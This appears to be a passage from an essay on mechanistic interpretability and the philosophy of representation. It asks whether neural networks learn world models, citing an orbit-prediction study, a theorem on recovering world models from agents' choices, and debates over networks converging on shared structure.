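Even if researchers exclude the worst mappings, several may remain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network contains one underlying explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers should try to match. In their view, a good explanation must match the network's intermediate steps at each layer as well as its outputs.

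In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct breakdown into parts. Some methods for dividing activations into simpler components find more or fewer components depending on the settings researchers choose. Many researchers treat this as a failure to find the true components, but biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level. The best breakdown may depend on whether the goal is to control a model's outputs or to predict how it will handle new inputs.

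Both views are partly right. A description in terms of neurons and one in terms of squares on a board can both be correct, just as descriptions of cells and organs can. But "it starts with $x + y$" and "it starts with $y + z$" are rival claims about the same step, and a difference in purpose doesn't make both true. Comparing the steps layer by layer is a sensible way to choose between them. However, an activation is a list of numbers, and researchers can compare it with "$x + y$" only if they already have a mapping between the two.

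### A network that predicts orbits

Researchers can avoid choosing a mapping by looking at how a network learns new tasks. For example, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan, compares a neural network with Kepler and Newton. Kepler accurately described the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Newton explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems.

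They simulated planets moving around stars according to Newton's laws and recorded their positions at regular intervals. This gave 10 million sequences, one per solar system, each with 1,000 observations. They trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its $R^2$ was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then tested whether the network had learned the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that matter in Newtonian mechanics. They created 100 small datasets in which the answers depended on these quantities in simple ways, trained the network a little further on each, and looked at its answers for other cases. If the network had organised orbits by these quantities, it should have given similar answers for orbits with similar values. But it often gave different answers for very similar orbits and similar answers for very different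 ones.

A second test used the force between a planet and its star:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant, so doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. After further training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network still predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

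A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, because a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move. A network could therefore predict orbits well without tracking the planet's mass, even though it would need the mass to calculate the force. This may explain part of the failure, but it wouldn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out the distance.

The result is good evidence that the network doesn't organise orbits in a way that makes Newton's law easy to learn. It is weaker evidence about which relation the network used to predict positions, since further training changes the weights. The network might rely on geometric regularities, as Kepler did, which are also facts about orbits.

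The same study shows more clearly what networks learn instead in Othello. Vafa and colleagues gave five kinds of network new tasks that depended on the board. Earlier training on Othello made four of the five more likely to give the same answer for different games that led to the same board, but it made all five less likely to give different answers for different boards. They were especially likely to give the same answer for two boards if the same moves were legal on both.

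A network trained to output the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This is consistent with the earlier finding that editing the board inside Othello-GPT changes its predictions, because a network can use the squares that matter for the next move and still get others wrong.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

A different approach starts with what a system can do. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an outsider can work out how an environment behaves from the choices of any agent that is good enough at reaching goals in it.

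The environment must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and at least two possible actions. The agent must be able to see the current state, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes must stay the same over time. The agent must also be competent at goals with up to $n$ steps, meaning that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its maximum failure rate.

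The method gives the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be met. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70 per cent of the time. It must choose whether to aim for the door to open at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times in its next ten pushes. A fully competent robot will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is 6 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 7. Someone who sees this switch can estimate, without touching the door, that it opens about seven times in ten.

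If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state and $\hat P$ is the outsider's estimate, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an ideal agent with $\delta = 0$ and a true probability of 0.5, goals of 51 steps give an estimate of that probability with an error of at most 0.1. If the agent may do only half as well as the best possible agent, the same accuracy requires goals of 101 steps. If an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, it may be impossible to learn anything about these probabilities from its choices.

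Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see their whole environment.

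### Does the agent use the model that an outsider recovers?

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. Suppose an engineer uses an accurate map of an office to work out the best action for every situation and goal, stores the answers in a table, gives the table to a robot and deletes the map. An outsider could recover the layout from the robot's choices. But the robot only looks up actions and never combines one link between rooms with another, so it isn't using a map.

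A real agent couldn't store such a table if it had to handle very many goals. In an environment with 20 states, there are about $10^{65}$ possible goals that consist of visiting 50 states in a set order, with repeats allowed. An agent that handles all of them must have a more compact method, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. It is therefore plausible that very general agents have models they use. But the proof requires the agent to succeed at only a small set of goals, so an outsider can also recover a model from an agent whose table would be quite short.

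The word "model" adds to the confusion because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. Geiger and colleagues compare such theorems to the result about unrestricted mappings. Both show that a certain structure must be recoverable, but not which internal states carry it or whether those states represent anything. Researchers would need the same kind of evidence here as for the planning robot, where changing a link in its map changed its routes in the right way.

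### Do networks converge on the structure of the world?

If many networks arrived independently at the same internal structure, it would be less likely that researchers had imposed it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses the best-known version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024). Huh and colleagues compared how different models arrange the same inputs. For example, an image model might place a dog close to a wolf and far from a car, and a language model might arrange the three words in the same way. They found that these arrangements become more alike as models get larger and better, even when the models learn from different kinds of data. They argue that this happens because all the models are approaching the structure of one underlying reality.

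Landau and Keren object that similar arrangements don't solve the disjunction problem. If two models both mistake horses for dogs in poor light, their arrangements will match whether their states represent dogs or anything that looks like a dog. The same objection applies to the dispute over whether language models represent the world or text. Two models' arrangements might match because both learned about cities or because both learned how people write about cities.

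Some of the reported similarities between models may also be accidental. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that larger models have more opportunities to match by chance. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, and those that remained were more local. Models may place the same things close together without converging on one overall structure, which Gröger and colleagues call an "Aristotelian" view.

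Huh and colleagues link their hypothesis to a view in the philosophy of science that successful theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. Defenders of that view usually argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Putnam made this no-miracles argument famous. By analogy, it would be a miracle if a network predicted so much so well without an internal model that matched the world.

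Larry Laudan answered Putnam in 1981 by listing successful theories that turned out to be false, including theories of phlogiston and the ether. Similarly, the orbit network's almost perfect predictions didn't show that it had learned Newtonian mechanics. Van Fraassen replied that current theories are successful because scientists have dropped the unsuccessful ones. This describes training almost literally, since training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good.

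Selection explains why a network succeeds on cases like those in training, but not why it also succeeds on very different ones. The no-miracles argument is therefore more convincing when a network does well on new kinds of task. Even then, it supports only the claim that *some* structure in the network matches something relevant to the task, without determining which structure or which relation.

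### What if there are many relations?

A trained network may use more than one relation to its target. Freeborn proposes a "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", which says that deep networks often understand their targets, but in a fragmented way. A network's internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the target, and its competence tends to come from many methods that each work in a limited area rather than from a few general principles. This would explain why a system can outperform people on some difficult tasks and fail at others that people find easy.

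In a common type of network, the units replace negative sums with zero, so the network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. Freeborn trained a network with 697 adjustable numbers to reproduce a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater, and it produced a patchwork of flat pieces. This alone doesn't make the network's understanding fractured, because flat pieces can approximate a single smooth surface, just as short straight lines can approximate a circle. The five incompatible force formulas are better evidence of fractured understanding, since no single law fits them all. The possible shortcuts in Othello endgames also suggest it.

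Suárez's account allows this, because a means of representation belongs to a particular user, time and context. An engineer can rely on different features of one drawing to answer different questions. Similarly, a network might use the whole board in the opening and only the squares around the remaining gaps in the endgame. Both would be means of representing the board, without either having to be the network's one true means.

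Researchers would then have to test different kinds of input separately. Suppose a hypothesis about the board correctly predicts the result of every swap in the first 30 moves of a game, but only 40 per cent of those in the last 30. The average of 70 per cent could be mistaken for a mediocre match throughout the game.

Researchers need some limit on how finely they divide the inputs. If they could propose a different relation for every position, they could explain any result, and the list of relations would be no better than a lookup table. A relation proposed for endgames should therefore also predict what happens in endgames that the researchers didn't use to find it.
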